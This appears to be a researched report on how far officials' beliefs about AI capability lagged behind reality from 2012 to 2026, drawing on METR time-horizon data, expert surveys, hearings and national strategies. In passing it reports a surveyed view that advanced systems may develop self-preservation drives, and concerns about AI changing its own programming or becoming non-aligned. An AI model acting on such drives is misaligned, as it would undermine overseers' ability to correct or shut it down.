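# How policymakers' beliefs about AI capability have lagged or matched reality, 2012 to 2026

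## What it means for officials to lag behind AI, and how that can be measured

Governments regulate, fund and buy artificial intelligence (AI) according to what their officials believe it can do. "Officials" here covers legislators, ministers, regulators, civil servants and military officers. In 2012 the leading AI systems labelled photographs. By late 2026 they were finishing software projects that take a skilled person about a week. In between, legislators held hearings, ministries published national strategies, the European Union passed a comprehensive AI law, and the United States and China came to treat AI as a matter of national power. The evidence on how well officials understood the technology is richest for the United States and patchier for the United Kingdom, the European Union and China.

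### Three kinds of belief

A mental model of AI is a person's beliefs about what AI can do, how fast it is improving and what that means for society. An official can be right about one of these and wrong about another. A legislator who used a chatbot every day in 2023 might have known its abilities well but assumed they would barely improve, and so made plans that didn't suit later systems, while a colleague who had never used one might have correctly expected rapid progress.

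Beliefs about AI's consequences are the hardest to mark right or wrong, because people who agree on the technical facts still disagree about them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of opinion. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives toward self-preservation. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, so the size of each cluster is uncertain. But because specialists disagree this deeply, regarding AI as a tool does not by itself show that an official is behind on what it can do.

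Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that one often cannot explain a government's decisions without knowing what its leaders believed about the world and other governments. Two leaders facing identical facts may act differently because they interpret them differently. Jervis did not regard this as stupidity, since nobody can interpret evidence without some prior theory. But evidence against a belief moves people less when it arrives in small pieces than when it arrives all at once, because they can explain away each piece. AI progress mostly arrives in small pieces, as a slightly better model every few months, so on Jervis's account officials' beliefs should stay the same for long stretches and then change suddenly.

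Officials can overestimate AI as well as underestimate it. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Its foreword warns of officials who treat AI as a war-winning weapon in one field while dismissing it in another.

### Belief lag and response lag

Belief lag is the time between a change in what AI can do and officials' recognition of it. Response lag is the time between that recognition and a rule or action that takes effect. A government that recognizes a change quickly but responds slowly looks, from outside, much like one that has not recognized it.

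The European Union's AI Act shows both lags. In mid-2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a model that could attempt many kinds of writing task it had not been specifically built for. The European Commission's draft law of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and set no rules for general-purpose models like GPT-3. The European Parliament voted for such rules in June 2023, and they began to apply in August 2025. If the Parliament's vote marks the moment of recognition, the belief lag was three years and the response lag a little over two. However, a draft from the Council, where the member states negotiate, had already named general-purpose systems in November 2021, chiefly to leave them outside the law. If that draft marks recognition instead, the belief lag was about a year and a half and the response lag nearly four years.

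### What surveys, hearings and documents can show

Most surveys of officials measure attitudes to AI, which limits their value as evidence of what officials believe it can do. They ask how worried officials are or whether they favour regulation, and a respondent can answer both questions without knowing what current systems can do. Forecasting questions are better because they show how fast officials expect AI to progress. Very few surveys test knowledge of present abilities. Busy officials are also hard to recruit, so researchers often use a convenience sample, meaning whoever they could reach, and those who agree to answer questions about AI have probably thought about it more than their colleagues.

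Hearing transcripts are good for tracing change because they give exact dates and words and cover the whole period. But they record what members chose to say in public, often from questions that staff wrote. A single naive-sounding question is weak evidence of ignorance, since senators often ask questions to get the reply on the record. When Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg in April 2018 how Facebook sustained a business in which users pay nothing, the clip spread as proof that Congress did not understand the internet. Hatch chaired the Senate Republicans' technology task force and may well have known the answer. It is better evidence when nobody in a whole hearing on AI raises a capability that experts were already discussing, though this still shows what members focused on more than what they knew.

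Strategies, laws and official reports commit an institution to a position, and officials act on them, but many offices negotiate that position over months. The text may therefore be out of date when it is published, even if some of its drafters knew about more recent developments. If such a document omits a topic, the drafters may not have thought of it or may have failed to agree on it.

Dating a belief confidently therefore requires more than one kind of source. Measuring whether it lagged also requires comparing it with what AI systems could do and what experts expected at the time.

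### What leading systems could do

For the years since 2023 the most useful single measure of ability is the time horizon, which METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of well-specified software tasks, and times them. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks of many steps by itself using software tools, then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task took people, and reads off the length at which the chance is one half. That length is the model's 50% time horizon. If the horizon is *h*, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

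*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter: with β equal to 1 it would be a quarter of *h*.

The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and the agent usually finishes much faster. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear success criteria, and need none of the background knowledge an experienced employee has, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that an employer can hand over any job of up to five hours. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) added that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

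The horizon has grown exponentially, and recently faster than before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used 228 tasks, put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models complete tasks that take a person about one working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

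We can use these rates to calculate how far an outdated belief falls short. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, an official whose beliefs are *L* months out of date underestimates it by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). At the long-run rate of one doubling in about seven months, a year-old estimate is too low by a factor of a little over three, and at one doubling every 3.6 months, by a factor of about ten.

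The table lists the reference points. Its horizons up to 2025 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*. The February 2026 figure is the one that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the last figure comes from Faisal's article.

| Date | Leading system | What it could do | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet (University of Toronto) | Recognised objects in photographs: the right label was among its five guesses about 85% of the time, against 74% for the runner-up | – |
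| March 2016 | AlphaGo (Google DeepMind) | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go; could do nothing else | – |
| Mid-2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Wrote fluent text and attempted new tasks from a few examples; unreliable | – |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Answered questions, drafted essays and wrote short programs for anyone with a browser; often invented facts | – |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Passed many professional exams written for people | 3.5 minutes |
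| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Handled text, images and speech in one model | 5–6 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | Worked as an agent on software tasks lasting hours | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | The same, on longer tasks | about 12 hours |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) and its successors and rivals | Completed long tasks in coding and mathematics where a computer can check the answer; weaker on work that needs judgment | about a working week |

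AlexNet and AlphaGo were narrow AI, each built for one kind of task. GPT-3 and everything below it in the table are general-purpose models. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models.

The later figures are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Human times in the November update are mostly estimates too. The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.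 Increasing the horizon tenfold is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the apparent rapid progress between mid-2024 and late 2025 was in a range where longer tasks are not much harder.

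A bigger doubt is how far these results apply to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released about tasks inside their own companies. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on such tasks is 33 times shorter at OpenAI, and 41 times shorter at Google, than METR-based estimates for the same models. Faisal gives the shorter horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The comparison is rough, since Naam converted scores from a different index into METR's hours, but other tests raise the same doubt. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, the staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,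 Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

An official who denied in December 2026 that AI could complete a week-long programming task was therefore behind, but one who doubted that AI could replace an experienced employee had good evidence.

### What experts expected

Officials' forecasts for a year like 2050 can't yet be checked against the facts, but they can be compared with what specialists thought at the time. In the longest series of surveys of this kind, AI researchers estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, held in 2016 with 352 respondents, and defines the term as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the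 Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the combined results of all three rounds. The date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of its arrival moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey, then to 2047 in the autumn of 2023, a year after ChatGPT, when 2,778 researchers took part.

Before that, forecasts had not been moving steadily earlier. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts in 2012 and 2013 about a less demanding milestone, and the experts gave even odds of reaching it by around 2040 to 2050. A separate survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave 2060 for human-level machine intelligence.

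The exact years in the researchers' forecasts deserve little weight. In 2023, half the researchers named the year by which they saw a given probability of machines doing every task, and their even-odds date was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for a given year, and their even-odds date was 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could do every occupation, which sounds nearly the same as every task, but the answer was 2116. Analysts must also fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls. An official's forecast is therefore out of line with the researchers' only if it differs from these dates by decades.

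*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a more recent survey of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey, run in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI about as able as people across most cognitive tasks. The report defines AGI more strictly, as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts' middle range was 2039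 to 2065. If the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100 is included, the date by which experts gave even odds is some years after 2050.

That is no earlier than the researchers' 2047, even though the panel's definition of AGI requires no physical skills and allows it to cost more than a human worker. The two dates do not show experts growing more cautious, because different people answered a different question. In answering the panel's question, people also have to predict what other panelists will agree on, and such forecasts are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier panel report after a mistake of this sort.

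Experts have also lagged behind events over much shorter periods. The panel's median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In mid-January, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 was at roughly 12 hours, and Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative.

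An official can be wrong about AI without lagging behind the experts. A minister who said in 2022 that human-level AI was probably forty years away was giving almost exactly the researchers' own estimate. If it arrives in the 2030s, the minister will have been wrong along with most of the field, and more briefings from those researchers would not have helped. A minister who gave the same answer in 2024 had fallen behind the experts, whose estimate had changed by then, and a briefing could have corrected that.

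## 2012 to 2017: the first official assessments

Between 2012 and 2015 legislators said very little about AI as a subject and talked instead about particular machines. Nevada, Florida and California had laws on self-driving cars by the end of 2012. The British House of Commons held a short debate on lethal autonomous robots in June 2013, and a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on self-driving cars that November. Jobs were the other recurring worry, and Congress came closest to a general discussion of AI in a May 2016 hearing on them, recorded in the Joint Economic Committee's *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation*. The first hearing billed as being about AI alone came that November, four years after AlexNet.

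The US Defense Department moved sooner, issuing Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems in November 2012, weeks after AlexNet won its image-recognition contest. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the White House's first report on AI, any weapon that can select and attack targets with lethal force by itself needs approval from senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. The directive neither prohibits nor encourages such weapons. It regulates what a weapon does, whatever software it runs on, so writing it did not require foreseeing the rise of deep learning, the technique behind AlexNet, in which many-layered networks learn patterns from large sets of data. The Pentagon kept the double review when it rewrote the directive in January 2023.

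### The White House report of October 2016

In May 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, set up a subcommittee on machine learning. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who was then a White House official, co-chaired it. White House staff co-hosted five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for information. The resulting report came out that October.

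The Council distinguished narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI covered specific applications, such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. General AI was a "notional future" system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The Council saw "a broad chasm" between the two. Researchers had tried for decades to reach general AI by extending narrow systems, with little progress, and each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods. The Council was also wary of past hype. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The Council therefore accepted what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away.

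*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the White House's 2016 report, cited expert forecasts that varied more than its word "consensus" suggests. A footnote gives a range for the arrival of human-level AI from 2030 to centuries away, and a later chapter cites Müller and Bostrom's survey for even odds by 2040. Yet in the covering letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that broadly human-level machines were "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, or by 2036. Someone who gives even odds for 2040 would hardly call 2036 very unlikely, so the White House had sided with the half of expert opinion that expected slower progress.

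Much of the advice the White House received was similar. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, reproduced some of the responses in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, wrote that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery thought it was decades away and perhaps unattainable. In an interview with *Wired*, Barack Obama spoke of "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are" and expected that people would see general AI coming in time to deal with it.

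Three months before the administration left office, the Council concluded that fears about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, namely to address the privacy, security and safety problems of existing systems and fund research on the long-term ones. This approach works only if officials get enough warning to change course later. Three of the 23 recommendations were meant to provide that warning. The subcommittee was to track milestones and report to senior officials, the government was to monitor progress abroad, and companies were to tell the government when milestones were near. Most of the others dealt with AI already in use or close to it, and included more basic research, proof that systems used in decisions about individuals were effective and fair, a framework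 for automated vehicles and drones, and a single policy on autonomous weapons. The Council also warned that competition might make the labs secretive and their progress harder to follow.

MIRI called the report very promising. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard, whose book *Super-Intelligent Machines* came out in 2002, objected to the whole scale of the assessment. The Council had written that many people compared AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard thought the right comparison was the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that minds have a physical basis, so engineers will eventually build better ones. He predicted that talking machines will become people's constant companions and gain great power to manipulate them, and that those who can afford the largest artificial brains will get further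 and further ahead of everyone else. He thought the White House's advice on transparency was weak because it underestimated the stakes. That advice dealt with state and local systems that receive federal money, while Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system.

The essay gives no date for human-level AI, so it doesn't contradict "at least decades". But Hibbard anticipated conversational AI better than the Council did, and OpenAI released ChatGPT six years later.

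### The British inquiry

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) is dated 12 October, the same day as the White House report. The MPs also found AI "narrow and specific", and noted that AlphaGo could only play Go. Their interim chair, Tania Mathias, said in WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) that AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars*.

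They were more open-minded than the White House about AI's long-term prospects. They gave no estimate for general AI, noted a continuing debate about whether it was possible, and quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". They had also heard from people who studied the question, since the written evidence listed in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), from a session that May, includes a submission from four organizations concerned with catastrophic risks.

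The committee was more critical of the government than of the technology. It had opened the inquiry because ministers, when asked, could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy. It called for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise the government, but thought it too soon for sector-wide regulation, according to Digital Watch's *UK parliamentary committee calls for proactive measures to tackle challenges*. In November 2017 the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation with a similar advisory role.

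### The Senate hearing of November 2016

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the hearing on 30 November 2016 as head of the Senate Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, gives his opening statement in full. He said that many people believed no technology would do more to shape the next 50 years, and that the United States must not cede its lead to China or Russia. His examples of "more recent breakthroughs" were speech recognition, self-driving cars, IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, and IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. He did not mention deep learning or AlphaGo's victory eight months earlier.

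Later Cruz asked how concerned people should be about AI and joked, "in a nod to Terminator, does anyone know when Skynet goes online?" (Route Fifty, 2016), referring to the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He also asked whether Elon Musk was right to worry that AI developers were "summoning the demon".

Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, answered that current technology was nowhere near Skynet, but that it was worth working out now how to stop systems from changing their own programming. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, called existing systems "idiot savants". Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, then a nonprofit lab less than a year old, thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*. The fullest account,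 the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016), records that the witnesses agreed there was no imminent threat but that it was time to start thinking about the dangers.

Brockman's range ran from 2026 to 2116. The year by which the surveyed researchers gave even odds, 2061, fell well within it. The range was a fair summary of expert opinion, but it gave senators no way to judge how urgent the matter was.

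The written testimony was bolder. Brockman told the senators in *Statement of Greg Brockman* that AI was "moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones". By general he meant systems that can do many tasks and improvise when they run into trouble, a lower bar than the White House's, which required human-level ability at all cognitive tasks. He wanted the government to measure these broader systems and forecast their progress. Moore (2016) wrote in *Testimony Submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* that deep learning could lead from narrow AI to a platform for a wide range of complex tasks.

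In the press accounts, no senator takes this up. John Thune, who chaired the full committee, asked how to win the "talent war" for AI specialists. Inverse reported that Bill Nelson of Florida asked what to do "if a whole occupation is suddenly displaced". According to CRA, the recurring theme was how to encourage innovation, and the advice the senators heard most often was to fund basic research.

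### JASON's advice to the Pentagon

The Defense Department had meanwhile asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, how close general AI was. JASON answered in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, published in January 2017.

JASON found that researchers had generally not made the breakthroughs that would let machines acquire knowledge in a general way, because progress was still coming one domain at a time. Machines could reason and plan in some open, uncertain settings, notably city driving, but without any element of general intelligence. JASON also found that researchers did not understand social cognition well enough to build machines that users would trust, and that engineers' methods for verifying that AI systems would do what people wanted were immature. It advised the Pentagon to keep its spending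 on AGI research modest, and wrote that to most computer scientists the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed".

JASON's briefers included someone with the opposing view, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the Hawking article that the Commons committee quoted. JASON's view was not universal outside computer science either. MIRI (2017) contrasted it with that year's World Economic Forum risk report, which called it prudent to consider how to avoid existential threats from an AI that improves itself.

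JASON's best argument, drawn from the history of Go, was that success at a task people associate with general intelligence is poor evidence of general intelligence. In 1997 a *New York Times* article had predicted that a computer victory over a human Go champion would show AI becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo later won without any general advance in machine reasoning, by combining deep learning with massive search and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and reward.

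But JASON also thought the same methods might come to handle a wider range of tasks. It described a picture of a street accordionist and asked whether a passer-by would put money in the tip bag. No system of the time could discuss that question, but JASON thought deep learning might be able to with enough data about human activities. By 2024, GPT-4o could hold such a conversation about a photograph.

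### AlphaGo and China's plan of July 2017

Horvitz (2016) warned senators in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* that AI's famous victories make the field seem to advance in large jumps, when researchers actually produce a steady stream of smaller innovations. Officials still notice the victories, and AlphaGo's is the one people most often credit with changing a government's policy.

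South Korea is the clearest case of a government reacting to AlphaGo. Within days of Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016, it announced an AI fund of about a trillion won, and President Park Geun-hye publicly thanked the "AlphaGo shock" for teaching Koreans the importance of AI in time. Britain shows that timing alone does not establish a cause. The Commons inquiry opened on 22 March 2016, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016), one week after the last game. The committee called AlphaGo's win a watershed, but said it was holding the inquiry because of the missing statement from ministers.

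China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan aimed to bring China level with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan. Two months before it was published, the Go program AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked player and a Chinese citizen, in Wuzhen, China. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's Chinese business, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into the space race.

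AlphaGo probably made the plan more ambitious and brought it forward, but Chinese leaders had already chosen to back AI. The State Council had named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before the match against Lee Sedol. Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to invest. Cruz's opening statement quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that competing with American firms in AI was "the biggest buzz in China's Internet industry". Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* in 2017 that the Lee match had made a deep impression on politicians. The Ke Jie match came too late to have started the plan. It took place only two months earlier, which is very little time for many ministries to agree on a national strategy, and AI had already appeared in the premier's annual work report in March 2017.

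### How well the assessments hold up

Officials described the AI of their day accurately. The White House reported that the best error rate on a standard image-recognition test had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. It also said, correctly, that such systems could do only one kind of task.

When the early assessments were wrong about the present, they usually expected too much of robots. In the summary of its study, JASON described self-driving vehicles as "limited less by technology than by policy". In a later chapter, it listed snow, missing lane markings and windblown garbage cans among the unsolved problems, and expected autonomous military ground vehicles to take at least another decade of hard work. The chapter was more accurate than the summary, since Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public only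 in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. The European Parliament got further ahead of the technology in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", legally responsible for the damage they cause.

Officials mostly repeated experts' predictions about the future of AI, many of which put advances too late. By 2023, the surveyed researchers had moved their even-odds date 14 years earlier. The White House's 20-year forecast runs until October 2036 and has not yet been proven wrong.

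The Council's categories failed sooner. It allowed for narrow systems and human-level ones, and considered it infeasible to generalize a narrow system into a broadly useful one, but GPT-3, in mid-2020, was neither narrow nor human-level. Brockman and Moore had described such systems in their written testimony. Researchers at the White House workshops had, in effect, described them too, when officials asked how to tell that general AI was approaching. Some suggested watching for a single method that could do work that had previously needed several. Others suggested transfer learning, in which a model trained on one task picks up others quickly, as when a translation program learns to write Russian poetry. A third group proposed a robot that could clean a house as well as a person. Nobody had built the robot by 2020, but GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could also translate and write verse.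 The first two milestones were therefore at least partly met less than four years after the White House published the list.

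## 2018 to November 2022: laws and strategies written for single-purpose systems

From 2018 to late 2022, officials who wrote about AI mostly thought of it as a collection of separate products, each with a known use. A government that thinks this way can leave each product to the regulator that already covers its field, such as cars, medicines or banking. This view fitted the systems of 2018. GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, fitted it less well, and GPT-3, which followed in June 2020, hardly fitted it.

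### The inquiries of 2018

In early 2018 a US House subcommittee on information technology held three hearings on AI. The first, on 14 February, was part one of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Game Changers* (2018). Some members knew a good deal about computing. The chair, Texas Republican Will Hurd, had a computer science degree, and Thomas Massie of Kentucky had worked at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1990s.

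Experts told Congress that AI was narrow. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that every new system, whether for medicine, driving or speech, meant "starting from scratch", with millions of new examples and a design made by hand. He said that a system that could handle several tasks without such retraining would be a major breakthrough, and that researchers were very far from it. He therefore advised Congress to regulate applications such as self-driving cars and talking toys rather than AI as a field, which he described as "amorphous" and fast-moving. Amir Khosrowshahi of Intel also asked for light regulation.

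This was an accurate account of AI in February 2018, but GPT-3 came out 28 months later. Massie also asked when a machine would pass the Turing test by conversing with people who cannot tell that it isn't human. Khosrowshahi said more than 20 years. Ian Buck of the chipmaker Nvidia said decades, and likened the question to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni thought true human-level intelligence was at least 20 to 25 years away, but said machines would pass the Turing test much sooner because it mostly measures human gullibility. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that judges in such a test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

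That September, Hurd and Robin Kelly of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, set out its conclusions in *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). They cited Etzioni's view that general systems were immature, took all their examples from narrow AI, and wrote that current products were largely limited to "specific, discrete tasks". On regulation, they advised first checking whether existing rules already covered a given risk, and changing them only where they did not.

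At the third hearing, in April, one member did ask about AI as a whole. Darrell Issa of California wanted to know whether the Commerce Department needed authority to control AI exports, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's transcript. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, replied that such controls "do not really apply here", because AI runs on consumer hardware and rests on mathematics people learn in high school. The point about hardware later stopped being true of the largest models, which came to require thousands of specialized chips to train. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the most advanced of these chips to China. Clark gave better advice when he asked the government to track AI capabilities so that it would have "a kind of early warning system".

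The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018) came out in the same month. The committee had heard 57 witnesses, received 223 written submissions, visited DeepMind and taken a lesson in programming a neural network. The report opens with an imagined day in which a phone picks the best moment to wake its owner, software sorts the email, a scanner reads a chest X-ray and a bank blocks a suspicious payment. Almost every item has a footnote citing a separate product or line of research. By "AI" the committee meant narrow AI unless it said otherwise, because there had been "little to no progress" on general AI, for which it cited the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. It thought the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing" than superintelligence. It advised against AI-specific regulation for the time being and thought existing regulators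 were best placed to handle AI in their own sectors.

The imagined day also includes a bank's telephone agent that the customer mistakes for a person, and a fraudulent email that copies the writing style of the reader's partner. So the committee foresaw some of what language models would do, but attributed it to several separate products. It also urged Britain to invest in methods other than deep learning, which was sensible, but the next large advance came from deep learning with more data and computing power. When the Lords debated the report that November, the astronomer Rees (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, called the report balanced and described AI as "still at the baby stage" compared with what its proponents expected.

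The committee did find one official definition that depended on general ability. Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for weapons capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction", and expected no such weapons for many years, if ever. The United States called a weapon autonomous if it could select and attack targets without further human intervention. The British definition left out weapons that other countries were already debating whether to ban, and a rule based on it would have had no effect until officials agreed that a machine had reached the required level of understanding. The committee asked the government to replace the definition within eight months.

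### A security commission and a British exception

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore, who had testified to the Senate in 2016. The commission approved its final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). GPT-3 had come out nine months earlier.

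The NSCAI commissioners treated AI as far more urgent than the 2018 inquiries had, but they still described it as a range of applications. In the *Final Report Executive Summary*, they wrote that AI "is not a single technology breakthrough" and borrowed Thomas Edison's phrase about electricity, "a field of fields". Chapters in the *Draft Final Report* (2021) covered individual fields, including warfare, autonomous weapons and intelligence. VentureBeat reported one recommendation that the intelligence agencies should seek to automate many tasks fully by 2030.

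Elsewhere in the final report, the commissioners did write that progress towards more general AI might come in leaps. They advised the government to monitor that progress and make sure that such systems stayed aligned with human goals. This was a small part of a report of more than 700 pages, most of which concerned money, talent, the organization of government and competition with China.

Six months later, the British government went further in its *National AI Strategy*, published on 22 September 2021. It said it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals differ from the ones people intended. It made the Office for AI, a small unit shared by two departments, responsible for coordinating assessments of long-term risk across government. It also promised "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI", and said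 central government would work with the security services to treat both narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue.

The strategy shows that somebody in a major government had absorbed the idea of dangerous general AI more than a year before ChatGPT, but it gave no date, so it is not evidence that ministers expected such AI soon. The passage came at the end of the chapter on governance and had little influence on regulation. When the government set out its plans for regulating AI in July 2022, it proposed to regulate by use, through existing regulators, who were to concentrate on identifiable risks rather than hypothetical ones.

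### What legislators noticed of GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019, OpenAI gave legislators a reason to notice GPT-2 by withholding the full model, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. Newspapers around the world covered the decision. In June, Clark was one of four witnesses at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on deepfakes, but the hearing was mainly about faked video and audio. In December 2020, six months after GPT-3, Congress passed the IOGAN Act to fund research into detecting synthetic media. The act is named after generative adversarial networks, the technique then behind most computer-made faces. Congress had recognized that AI could fabricate convincing material but focused on images rather than text. No congressional hearing before ChatGPT seems to have had GPT-3 as its main subject.

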